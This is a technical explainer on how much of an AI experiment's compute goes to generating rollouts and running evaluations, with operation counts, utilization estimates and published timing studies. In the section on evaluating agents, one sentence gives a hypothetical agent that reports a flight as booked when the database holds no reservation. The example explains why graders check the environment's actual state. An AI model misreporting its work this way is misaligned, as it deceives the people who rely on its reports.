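# Rollout and Evaluation Inference as a Share of AI Experiment Cost

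## How a language-model experiment uses compute

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers use computing power, or compute, either to update the weights or to run the model with the weights fixed, which is called inference. Chatbot users see only inference, but research also needs a lot of it, because in many experiments the model must attempt thousands of tasks before researchers can improve it or measure how good it is.

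Pretraining, the first stage, uses almost all its compute to update the model's weights. In a forward pass, the model reads passages from a fixed corpus and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A backward pass then calculates how to adjust every weight to make the actual next token more likely. Because the text already exists, the chips can process all positions in a passage at once, and later experiments can reuse the corpus. Later stages add narrower skills. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) describes the sequence for Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which runs from pretraining through fine-tuning on worked examples and on preferences between answers to reinforcement learning. Much of the compute goes to runs that outsiders never see, which come before the run that produces the named model. *Final training runs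 account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, points to trial runs at various scales, the generation of synthetic data and models that companies never release.

### One step of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the dataset supplies only tasks, such as a maths problem or a bug to fix, and the model writes its own training text. Researchers call the model in training the policy, and one complete attempt at a task, including any tool calls, a rollout. The survey by Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, sets out the loop, which goes as follows when nothing overlaps:

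1. A controller draws a batch of B tasks.
2. The generating machines sample G rollouts for each task, B × G in all. In a test on coding tasks, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, used 32 problems and 16 rollouts per problem, so each batch held 512.
3. A verifier scores every rollout. For code, it can run the program against tests in a sealed-off environment; where no program can check the result, another model may act as judge.
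4. The trainer converts the scores into advantages, numbers that express how much better or worse each rollout did than expected.
5. The trainer updates the weights, so that tokens from rollouts with positive advantages become likelier and tokens from the others less likely.
6. The system copies the new weights to the generating machines, and the loop starts again.

The time for a whole run is then the time spent on generation, scoring, updating and copying, summed over all N steps. N depends on how the team generates and uses rollouts. If a change halves the time per step but the policy also learns half as much per step, reaching a given level of quality takes just as long. This is why Gholipour and colleagues define efficiency as the cost of first reaching a stated level of quality.

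### Why the training data expire

Rollouts, unlike a pretraining corpus, become less useful as the model changes. The update rule estimates how to raise the current policy's average score, so it needs samples of what that policy does now. Rollouts from an earlier version contain mistakes the model may no longer make and omit approaches it has since learned. Trainers can correct for a small gap by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and they clip that ratio to limit the size of each update. This lets them make a few passes over the same batch before discarding it. In *Lecture 4* of a course on post-training, Lambert gives two to six passes as a common range for PPO, an older algorithm, and warns that beyond about six the policy has drifted too far.

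*DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares two versions of fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers. One version sampled the answers from the initial model, and the other sampled them from the current model. The two performed about equally at first, when the current model still resembled the initial one, but later in training, sampling from the current model did clearly better on both benchmarks. The comparison covers only one small model on maths questions, so it supports regenerating answers during training but doesn't settle how often a team must do so.

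### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A language model first processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, which is called prefill. It then generates the answer one token per step, because each token depends on the ones before it. This phase is called decode. Every layer computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. The KV cache stores these vectors so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for the entire preceding text at every new token.

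Prefill keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, but decode leaves them mostly idle. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that during decode the chip loads large weight matrices from memory, uses them once for a single token, and must load them again for the next. Running many rollouts in parallel lets the chip use each load of the weights for all of them, but it must still read each rollout's cache separately, regardless of batch size.

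These caches are large. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give the size in bytes as

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number.

For a model built like Llama 3.1 70B, with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number, the key-value cache takes 320 KiB per token. A sequence of 32,000 tokens therefore needs about 10 GiB, one of 128,000 tokens needs about 40 GiB, and a hundred sequences of 32,000 tokens need nearly 1 TiB. *Stream2LLM* (2026) calculates that an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 4 GB for 32,000 tokens. Memory therefore limits how many rollouts can run at once. Under standard attention, each decode step reads the whole cache, so writing T tokens after a prompt of S tokens means reading TS + T(T−1)/2 cached positions in total. When the prompt is short, doubling the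 length of the answer roughly doubles the cache and nearly quadruples the reading.

Rollout generation produces tokens one at a time, but the weight update can process them in parallel because the text is already complete. The trainer can compute the probability of every token in a single forward pass, much as in pretraining, and then run the backward pass.

Teams generate rollouts with the same software that serves chatbot users, but the workload differs. If the trainer waits for the full batch, the batch takes as long as its slowest rollout, so a low average generation time helps little. Each weight update also invalidates the existing caches, because they were computed with the old weights. According to Gholipour and colleagues, tool use adds further overhead from repeated prefills as the context grows and from waiting for the tools to respond.

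### Scoring a group, and groups that teach nothing

Most open models now learn through some variant of GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, which came out of the DeepSeekMath work. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict what score to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average of the group instead:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

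Suppose the policy attempts a problem four times and succeeds once, scoring 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The success receives an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or +1.73, and each failure receives (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or −0.58. In the basic method, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, so a clumsy step in the successful attempt is reinforced as much as the decisive one.

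For pass-or-fail scores, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, reduce the formula to √(failures ÷ successes) for a success and −√(successes ÷ failures) for a failure. Successes therefore get more weight when they are rarer, and a single success in sixteen attempts gets +3.87. They object that a lucky guess gets the same weight as a reasoned answer. On a question with four options, blind guessing would succeed in four of sixteen attempts on average.

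If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The team has then spent compute on four rollouts whose scores provide no training signal. *ExTra* (2026) includes a short proof that the part of the gradient that comes from the scores is zero in this case, leaving only the separate penalty that some runs impose for drifting from a reference model.

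How often all the scores in a group are identical depends on the difficulty of the task. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, a group of G has identical scores with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. With G = 8, that is under 1% at p = 0.5 and 43% at p = 0.9. Doubling the group to 16 lowers the 43% to 19% but takes twice as much compute for generation. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) logged a standard run on a set of competition maths problems with groups of eight. The scores were identical in 58.77% of 16,882 training steps, which left more than 46 million tokens without any signal from the score. The proportion rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. On a coding run with a much larger model, Chen and colleagues found that all sixteen rollouts succeeded on 55% of problems, on average. A better choice of tasks would lower both figures.

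*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) interprets the same mathematics more favorably, as showing that GRPO concentrates learning on tasks at the edge of the policy's ability. That is correct, but GRPO still spends compute generating rollouts for tasks that are too easy or too hard. A popular variant called DAPO discards uninformative groups and draws replacements, but *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that it can do so only after the rollouts have finished. Saving that compute requires predicting which prompts will be uninformative before generating the rollouts. The Olmo 3 team, for instance, filtered out prompts that the model already solved too often, but the filtering also required inference.

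### Evaluating agents

An agent is a model that works over many turns, calling tools and adapting to what they return. Researchers evaluate an agent by giving it tasks in a controlled environment and checking what it achieves. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at a task, and a grader as the logic that scores the attempt. A good grader checks the state of the environment as well as the agent's account of it, because an agent may report a flight as booked when the database holds no reservation. Results vary between attempts, so evaluators run several trials per task. Succeeding every time is harder than succeeding on average, since an agent that succeeds 75% of the time completes three trials in a row only about 42% of the time.

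A trial uses compute much as a rollout does, except that no weight update follows, so nearly all the model compute in an evaluation is inference. Teams run evaluations throughout a project, testing checkpoints on held-out tasks during training and rerunning older suites to find abilities that a change has broken. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), a team tuning an agent evaluates it again after each change to the prompt, model or scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools), and does the same for every baseline it compares. One pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a software-engineering benchmark, can cost more than $2,200.

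### Where the costs may be heading

Whether experiments that use rollouts and evaluations become cheaper or more expensive depends partly on whether the efficiency gains that lower the cost of pretraining also apply to rollouts and evaluations. A model that needs less computation per token could reduce the cost of all three. But when memory limits decoding speed, a better training corpus or a method that keeps arithmetic units busier during large matrix multiplications may not make decoding faster.

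Longer tasks can make an attempt more expensive even as token prices fall. If the price of a token drops to a tenth but an attempt needs thirty times as many tokens, the attempt costs three times as much. Morrison and colleagues found that the cost per token in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning was comparable to that of ordinary inference. The training was expensive because it repeatedly needed rollouts, which averaged over 10,000 tokens for the reasoning models.

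### What "share of cost" can mean

Generation's share of the resources used in an experiment depends on whether it is measured in machine time or energy. In the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3 32B Instruct, the generating and training machines used the same number of GPU-hours, so generation accounted for 50% of machine time. But generation consumed an estimated 3,575 kWh and training 768 kWh, so generation accounted for 82% of the energy. The training GPUs drew little power because they spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for rollouts.

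Time is a natural measure of each phase's share of a step when the phases run one after another. When they overlap, their durations no longer add up to the length of the step, so people tend to count machines instead. In one of their coding runs, Chen and colleagues gave 192 GPUs to generation and 64 to training, a 75% share for generation, and the trainer still waited for 30% of the time. Generation's share of spending is usually close to its share of machines, since a rented chip costs the same idle or busy. Its share of arithmetic operations can be well below its share of chip-hours, because decode leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Epoch AI similarly cautions that its figures for research and final training runs measure spending, and that research workloads tend to use their chips less fully.

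The share of compute that goes to rollouts depends on the total it is measured against. Generating rollouts used 87% of the energy in the post-training specific to Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. All reinforcement learning, including failed and exploratory runs, used 17% of the whole Olmo 3 project's GPU-hours, excluding synthetic data production.

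## Calculations of what generation and weight updates cost

Counting arithmetic operations gives an estimate of generation's share without measurements. The estimate is about a quarter, but converting operations into machine time raises it considerably.

### Counting the operations

A forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of active parameters, because the model multiplies each weight it uses by a number and adds the result to a running sum. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, N counts only the weights used for that token. The backward pass takes about 4N operations per token because it needs two matrix multiplications of the same size for every one in the forward pass. One carries the error signal back to earlier layers, and the other works out the change to the weights. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement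 Learning Post-Training* (2025) adds the two passes to get the standard figure of 6N operations per token for training.

For a model with N parameters, generation uses only forward passes, which take 2N operations per token. The trainer then processes the finished text again at 6N per token, because the generating software doesn't keep the intermediate values that a backward pass needs. Generation therefore accounts for 25% of the 8N total. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies this count to a model with 7 billion parameters. Eight rollouts of 4,200 tokens on one problem take 8 × 8N × 4,200, or about 1.9 × 10^15 operations, and 50 training steps with 128 problems per step take 1.2 × 10^19.

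The count leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. In a model built like Llama 3 70B, attention takes as much computation as the 2N term at a context of roughly 53,000 tokens. Including it would still leave generation's share at 25%, because the formulas in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) make the attention term three times as large in training as in inference, like the main term. Long prompts lower the share. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) points out that the generating software processes a prompt once for a whole group of rollouts, while the trainer processes it again with every rollout. With groups of eight and prompts as long as the answers, generation's share falls to 16%.

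### Why decoding leaves the arithmetic units idle

Each decode step has to read the weights and the KV cache from memory. *EfficientRollout* (2026) estimates the delay with the standard roofline model, in which a step takes whichever is longer:

bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth, or operations ÷ arithmetic rate.

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform 989.5 trillion operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives similar figures of 281 for Nvidia's B200 and 247 for AMD's MI300X.

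Decoding a single rollout uses only 1/295, or 0.34%, of an H100's peak arithmetic rate. To generate one token, a model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each reads 140 GB of weights and performs 140 billion operations. At the H100's rates, the reading takes 42 milliseconds of chip time and the arithmetic takes 0.14 milliseconds. (The weights don't fit on one H100, but splitting them over several chips shortens both times equally.) When the model processes a finished text of 4,000 tokens in parallel, it uses each weight 4,000 times per load and performs about 4,000 operations per byte, so arithmetic becomes the limit, as it does in the weight update.

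For a batch of b rollouts, each with a context of s tokens, Singh gives the operations per byte as

b × (2P + 4 × L × q × d × s) ÷ (P × w + 2 × b × L × k × d × s × w).

Here P is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, q the number of query heads, k the number of key-value heads, d the size of a head and w the bytes per stored number. In the denominator, the first term counts the weights, which the whole batch shares, and the second counts the separate caches. Dividing the result by 295 gives the highest utilization an H100 could reach. For Llama 3 70B the formula yields these ceilings:

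| Context per rollout | 1 rollout | 32 rollouts | 256 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.3% | 10% | 55% |
| 8,000 tokens | 0.4% | 8% | 17% |
| 32,000 tokens | 0.5% | 5% | 7% |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.9% | 3.5% | 3.8% |

A larger batch solves most of the problem when contexts are short but hardly helps when they are long, because reading the caches then accounts for most of the memory traffic. Singh calculates that cache traffic overtakes weight traffic at 13,400 tokens with 32 rollouts and at 1,700 tokens with 256. In this model eight query heads share each cached key and value, so at 2 bytes per number each byte of cache supports eight operations, however large the batch. At 128,000 tokens, generation cannot exceed 11.3 operations per byte at any batch size. The table also doesn't account for memory capacity. At 32,000 tokens each, 256 caches take up 2.7 TB, more than the combined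 memory of thirty H100s.

Utilization falls as a batch proceeds, because contexts lengthen and fewer rollouts remain unfinished. In *SortedRL*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined a batch of 512 in which 80% of the rollouts ended within 3,000 tokens, while about 5% could run up to the length limit. Unless the system supplies new work, the last few long rollouts decode almost alone, at a utilization near or below 1%.

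### From operations to machine time

Dividing operations by utilization converts them into machine time. Suppose training reaches 40% of a chip's peak and decoding 5%. Both figures are assumptions. For each token, generation then takes 2N ÷ 0.05 = 40N units of machine time and the update takes 6N ÷ 0.40 = 15N, so generation accounts for 40/55, or 73%. If decoding reaches only 2%, generation takes 100N and its share is 87%. In general,

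generation's share = 1 ÷ (1 + 3 × decoding utilization ÷ training utilization).

Generation's share of the time depends only on the ratio of the two utilizations. It is 50% when decoding is a third as efficient as training, and 25% when the two are equally efficient.

Decoding often uses less than 5% of peak arithmetic in practice. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) benchmarks the generation of rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens on one machine with eight A100 chips. The team's older software reached 0.30% of peak arithmetic and 12.9% of memory bandwidth. Several improvements, most importantly letting generation continue while new weights arrived, raised these figures to 1.01% and 43.2%. The table's ceiling for 32 rollouts at 32,000 tokens is 5.1% of peak arithmetic, but a system that used 43% of the bandwidth would reach about 2.2%, which helps explain why 2% is a reasonable assumption.

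Other workloads do better. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) measured 3.3% to 10% for audio models on a single H100 with batching, and 0.1% to 0.3% without it. It tested ordinary inference with a maximum length of about 16,000 tokens, so it is weaker evidence about long rollouts than the Olmo benchmark.

Training utilization varies just as widely. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports an average of 56% on H100s for conventional training on a fixed corpus. In one of Chen and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the trainer reached only 10.5% on a large mixture-of-experts model, with some of the trainer's data structures moved to CPU memory. Published figures for reinforcement learning can also mislead. According to *Planner-R1* (2025), the utilization that the popular framework verl displays covers only the policy update, not generation.

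Generation's share of machine time varies widely across combinations of these measurements. It is 93% with training at 40% utilization and decoding at Olmo's 1%, and 65% with training at 56% and decoding at 10%. It falls to 26% if the trainer is as slow as Chen's and decoding is as efficient as the best audio model's. These pairings mix different models and machines, so they show how sensitive the share is to utilization but don't estimate any actual run. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured rollouts at 84% to 91% of step time, which is consistent with the calculation for low decoding utilization.

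Which of two methods uses more compute can depend on whether compute is measured in operations or machine time. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and never runs a backward pass. Evolution strategies used 90,000 rollouts and GRPO used 19,200, but GRPO needed 1.2 to 1.3 times as many operations. At the assumed utilizations of 5% for generation and 40% for weight updates, evolution strategies would take about 2.7 times as much machine time as GRPO.

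*sGPO* (2026) likewise assumes that generation takes little compute compared with training. It proposes sampling eight answers to every question before training, on the grounds that a token takes 2N operations in inference alone and an effective 12N in training. Under the same assumptions as above, the ratio falls from 6 to about 1.6 when measured in machine time. Sampling in advance may still save time overall, but it has to avoid much more training than it would if the ratio were 6.

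### Discarded, reused and rescored rollouts

The 25% holds only if the trainer uses every rollout exactly once. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) gives a more general FLOP count, 2N × tokens sampled + 6N × tokens trained on, in which the two token totals can differ. The table applies this formula to several common cases, again assuming 5% utilization for decoding and 40% for everything else.

| Case | Generation : everything else, per token kept | Share of operations | Share of machine time |
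|---|---|---|---|
| Each rollout used once | 2N : 6N | 25% | 73% |
| Two-thirds of rollouts discarded | 6N : 6N | 50% | 89% |
| Four training passes per rollout | 2N : 24N | 8% | 40% |
| Reference model added | 2N : 8N | 20% | 67% |
| Reference model and old-policy pass added | 2N : 10N | 17% | 62% |
| PPO with four models of equal size | 2N : 18N | 10% | 47% |

Discarding two-thirds of rollouts is realistic. According to the Olmo 3 report, DAPO generated rollouts for three times as many prompts as each batch needed, to allow for uninformative groups. In one of Chen and colleagues' coding runs, the system launched more rollouts than it needed and discarded the 60% that hadn't finished when the batch was full.

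In agent training, generation can exceed weight updates by a much wider margin. *Divergent Paths* (2026) counted operations for an agent with 8.2 billion parameters and found that generation accounted for 89% of them, before adjusting for utilization. The count included both reading prompts and writing answers, and the trainer skipped groups whose scores were all the same. The 89% share implies that the model processed about 24 tokens during generation for every token it trained on.

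Reusing rollouts lowers generation's share of the cost by adding weight updates, so a lower share doesn't by itself mean a cheaper experiment. Four passes over the same rollouts cost more than one, and they save money only if the model then needs fewer fresh rollouts to reach the same quality.

A reference model, a frozen copy used to keep the policy from drifting, adds one forward pass over each rollout, or 2N operations per token. Some systems add another 2N to recompute the probabilities that the old policy gave each token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the reference pass, while the Olmo 3 team dropped it. Both passes are inference because they don't update the model, and including them brings inference to half of all operations. But they process finished text in parallel, so they take much less machine time than decoding. PPO needs the most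 extra work. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, list forward passes through a reference model, a reward model and a critic (the network that predicts scores), plus training the critic alongside the policy.

### The limit on partial speed-ups

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture, gives the benefit of speeding up one part of a process. If a part accounts for a share s of the cost, and a new method divides that part by g and leaves the rest unchanged, the total falls by a factor of

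1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/g).

If generation takes 73% of machine time, doubling its speed makes the whole step 1.6 times as fast, and quadrupling it makes the step 2.2 times as fast. Even instant generation would make the step only 3.7 times as fast, because the updates would remain. After the fourfold speed-up, generation takes just 40% of the remaining time, so further improvements to it help less. The possible gain from faster updates is much smaller. Instant updates would make the step 1.38 times as fast if generation takes 73% of the time, and 1.15 times as fast if it takes 87%. Mistaking generation's 25% share of operations for its share of time would wrongly suggest working on the trainer first.

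The same law applies within a decode step, because compressing the KV cache doesn't reduce the traffic from the weights. Singh calculates the speedup from storing the cache in 2 bits per number instead of 16, for Llama 3 70B at 128,000 tokens. With one rollout, the weights account for most of the traffic, and decoding becomes 1.25 times as fast. With 32 rollouts, it becomes 4.8 times as fast. If generation takes 73% of the training step, speeding up decoding 4.8 times makes the full step 2.4 times as fast. Singh's figures are upper bounds from the traffic formula, and such severe compression can also degrade the rollouts.

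Amdahl's law applies when phases run one after another. If generation and training overlap on separate machines, a step takes about as long as the slower of the two. In one representative Olmo 3 run, steps averaged 1,000 seconds, with generation running the whole time and training taking 125 seconds. Speeding up generation would shorten such a step proportionally, up to a factor of eight. Beyond that, training would be the slower phase, and faster generation would not shorten the step further.

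### What the calculations leave out

Operation counts leave out the time chips spend idle. A system that hands out a fixed batch and waits for the longest rollout can waste up to (maximum length − mean length) ÷ maximum length of its generating capacity. Olmo 3's rollouts averaged 14,628 tokens with a limit of about 32,000, which would have wasted up to 54%, so the team replaced each finished rollout with a new one immediately. He and colleagues observed GPU idleness of over 46% in existing systems, and in one step the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the rollout phase. The formula can account for idle time as lower utilization. If the generating chips are idle for half the phase, utilization falls from 5% to 2.5% and generation's share rises from 73% to 84%.

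Besta and colleagues add that a system can pass finished rollouts on for scoring while longer ones continue. This reduces waiting but can't shorten an individual rollout.

Agents also wait for tools, and the environments where they run code can fail. When Chen and colleagues tried to run 960 rollouts at once, they exceeded their account limits with the company hosting the environments. Some environments failed to start, and at least one took an hour. They cut back to 96, which worked but left the generating machines underused. In other experiments, environment failures caused many of their failed runs, usually late in the run, after the generating and training machines had done most of the work.

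## Timing studies of reinforcement-learning steps

Timing a real run includes the idle time that operation counts leave out. Most published timings come from synchronous training, in which the phases run one after another. Generation's measured share of the time ranges from 32% to over 95%, depending on the workload and how the team runs it.

### What the studies measured

The highest shares come from large models writing long answers. He and colleagues trained models with 32 billion parameters using GRPO and allowed answers of up to 16,000 tokens. Rollouts took 91% of the time on maths and 84% on code. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, they took over 95%. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) timed three production workloads on up to 256 Nvidia H800 chips, with some answers reaching 96,000 tokens. Rollouts took 87% of the time for Kimi K2, a very large model from the Chinese company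 Moonshot AI, 84% for Moonshot's smaller Moonlight, and 63% for Qwen2-VL-72B, which also reads images.

*RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the step time for one 14-billion-parameter model on three kinds of task. Updates took 21% to 23% of the time. Scoring took 5% on maths, 7% when a 7-billion-parameter AI judge did it, and 13% on code, where the verifier runs each program. Rollouts took the remaining 66% to 72%.

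Several smaller runs produced lower figures. *CTRL* (Yang, Li and Wen, 2026) timed eight workloads on four-chip machines, and generation took 32% to 71% of the step. In a test included in the survey by Gholipour and colleagues, a model generated answers whose lengths matched production traffic on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and rollouts took 49%. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2026) reported a share of at least 50% across a range of batch sizes for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four of Nvidia's older A40 chips. The table gives a selection of results. The shares for *EfficientRollout* were calculated from its published timings in seconds.

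| Study | Model and hardware | Task | Token limit | Rollout share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 32B | Maths | 16,000 | 91% |
| He and colleagues | 32B | Code | 16,000 | 84% |
| Gao and colleagues | 14B, 32 H800s | Maths | 16,000 | 72% |
| Gao and colleagues | 14B, 32 H800s | Code | 16,000 | 66% |
| Yang and colleagues | 8B, 4 A800s | Maths | 16,000 | 70% |
| Yang and colleagues | 14B, 4 H100s | Maths | 16,000 | 55% |
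| *EfficientRollout* | 8B, 8 A100s | Maths | 8,000 | 68% |
| *EfficientRollout* | 14B, 8 A100s | Maths | 8,000 | 57% |
| Yang and colleagues | 8B, 4 RTX 4090s | Short programs | 8,000 | 32% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | 32B, 16 Ascend 910Bs | Production lengths | Set by trace | 49% |

Two widely repeated figures have weaker support. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) states that rollouts take over 90% of training time, but cites an earlier paper for the number. Its own experiments, on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and eight chips, measured answer lengths and tokens per second. The survey by Gholipour and colleagues cites *APRIL* as one of two sources for "over 90%", so not every paper that repeats the figure adds evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues give "up to 70%" for answers of 16,000 tokens, but the breakdown they plot comes from an 8-billion-parameter model with answers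 limited to 4,000 tokens.

Most of these timings come from papers that propose a way to speed up rollouts, and the baseline is usually a synchronous system in which every machine waits for the last rollout. The researchers therefore have a reason to choose workloads where that wait is long. The timings also tend to cover few steps. Gholipour and colleagues, for example, averaged the first 60. In one run by He and colleagues, the mean answer grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps, so a profile of the early steps can miss the most expensive part of a run.

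Rollouts' share of step time also differs from their share of a laboratory's budget. Even if rollouts took 90% of the time in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, which used 17% of the project's GPU-hours, they would account for only about 15% of the total.

### Why the shares differ

Longer answers usually raise the rollout share. Gholipour and colleagues kept the prompts, model and machines the same and scaled up the answer lengths to imitate long reasoning, and the rollout share rose from 49% to 58%.

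Longer answers don't necessarily raise generation's share of step time, because they also give the trainer more tokens to process. Yang and colleagues ran a base model and a reasoning model, both with 8 billion parameters, on the same four A800 chips with 128 rollouts per step. The average answer was 658 tokens for the base model and 9,405 for the reasoning model, but generation took a similar share of the step, 71% and 70%. The share spent on updates rose from 19% to 28%, while the share spent switching the chips between generation and training fell from 10% to 1%.

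How far the longest answers exceed the rest seems to matter more for rollouts' share of step time. *TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) compared two workloads on a 14-billion-parameter model. On competition maths problems, the median answer was 5,434 tokens and many answers reached the limit of about 8,000. On a mixture of tasks, the median was 366 tokens, but the longest 1% exceeded 6,000. Rollouts took 645 seconds per step on the maths problems and 238 on the mixture, but they made up 66% of step time on maths and 76% on the mixture. These numbers imply that the other phases took about 330 seconds on maths and 75 on the mixture. A batch of mostly short answers takes little time to train on, but a few long answers can still delay the step.

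Model size has no consistent effect on the share of step time spent on rollouts. On the same maths data, *EfficientRollout* measured a share of 62% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 57% for a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. The larger model needed 54% more time for rollouts but 88% more for everything else. In the TAILROLL tests, the share rose from 50% at 14 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion. A larger model slows both generation and updates, and the hardware and software determine which slows down more.

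The number of rollouts per step affects generation's share in several ways. When there are few rollouts, adding more increases generation time only slightly because they share each load of the weights, while the trainer's work grows in proportion. Jiang and colleagues found that beyond a certain batch size, generation time grew in proportion too. A larger batch is also more likely to include a very long answer. If 1% of answers are extremely long and lengths are independent, a batch of 128 has a 72% chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 1,024 almost certainly does. But Qin and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths, so adding rollouts per prompt raises this chance less than adding prompts does.

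Discarding uninformative groups raises generation's share further. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DAPO and generated up to 5.7 times their set batch size in rollouts per step.

The rollout share of step time also depends on the number of machines. Suppose that eight machines take 100 seconds for rollouts and 60 for updates, and that the longest rollout alone takes 80 seconds. Rollouts then account for 63% of the step. With 32 machines, updates could fall to 15 seconds, but rollouts can't drop below 80, so their share rises to 84% even though the work is the same. This may partly explain why He and colleagues, who profiled a maths run on 64 GPUs, report a much higher share than Yang and colleagues, who used four chips at the same token limit. The models and data also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of machine count.

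### Writing tokens and waiting for the slowest rollout

A rollout phase ends only when its last rollout does, so its duration includes time GPUs spend waiting as well as time they spend generating tokens. In their 64-GPU run, He and colleagues found 76% idle time for the first GPU to finish. This was the highest in the run, since every other GPU finished later and waited less.

For an average over all machines, the TAILROLL study uses the bubble ratio:

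bubble ratio = 1 − (total busy time of all engines) ÷ (number of engines × length of the phase).

An engine here is a copy of the model running on one or more chips. The ratio ranged from 17% to 33% across six workloads with the 14-billion-parameter model. It reached 57% in a run with the 32-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues measured 74% in their own baseline.

Multiplying the bubble ratio by the rollout share gives the fraction of a step that an average engine spends waiting for other engines. On the mixture of tasks, rollouts took 76% of the step and the bubble ratio was 25%, so an average engine spent 19% of the step waiting and 57% generating. In the 32-billion-parameter run, rollouts took 55% of the step, but an average engine spent 31% of the step waiting and only 24% generating. The rollout shares alone don't show that the two runs would benefit from different improvements.

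The bubble ratio understates the waste because an engine with one rollout left counts as fully busy, even though it uses about 1% or less of its arithmetic capacity. Qin and colleagues found that in the Qwen2-VL-72B workload, only a few very long rollouts were still running for nearly half of the rollout phase. In the RollPacker tests, three-quarters of the answers ended within about 1,100 tokens, while the longest reached 16,000.

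Spreading the work more evenly can't remove most of this delay. The TAILROLL study calculates the shortest possible phase as

max(average busy time per engine, time taken by the longest rollout).

In every workload, the longest rollout determined how long the rollout phase lasted. In one run with a median rollout time of 5 seconds, a single step lasted 94 seconds because its longest rollout took that long. The median step took only 0.3% to 1.4% longer than the calculated minimum, and a scheduler given every answer's length in advance finished within 0.2% of the ordinary scheduler's time. Shortening the phase therefore requires generating the longest rollout faster or stopping it early.

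### Agents that work over many turns

*ROSE* (Gao et al.) timed five synchronous steps of agent training on 16 H800 chips, with up to 32,000 tokens per response. An 8-billion-parameter model learned FrozenLake, a small navigation game, and a 32-billion-parameter model learned household tasks in the text-based environment ALFWorld. Rollouts took over 70% of the time. Three-quarters of them finished within the first 30% of the rollout phase, so the slowest rollouts hold up agent training too. In *Heddle* (2026), the longest agent rollout took more than four times as long as the median.

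Rollouts took a higher share on software engineering tasks. In *PEARL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs to fix, with 32 GPUs for rollouts and eight for training. Rollouts still took 81.8% of the combined time of the two phases, or 4.5 times as long as training. With four times as many GPUs, they used 18 times as much GPU time as training, or about 95% of the total, excluding idle time between phases.

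Adding rollout GPUs had diminishing returns. Increasing their number from 16 to 24 shortened the rollout phase by 10.3%, and increasing it to 32 saved a further 8.9% of the original time. Zhu and colleagues estimate that even with unlimited GPUs, each handling one rollout at a time, the phase would take 216 seconds, compared with 164 seconds for training. This estimate is optimistic because it uses the average rollout time rather than the longest.

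Agents read far more tokens than they write, but writing still takes most of the time on the machines that generate rollouts. In a sample from a 30-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, decode took 74% of the time to produce 3% of the tokens, and prefill processed the other 97% in the remaining time. Waiting for the environment takes additional time. *Let It Flow* (2025) cites other researchers' figure of more than 15% of total training time for environment interaction.

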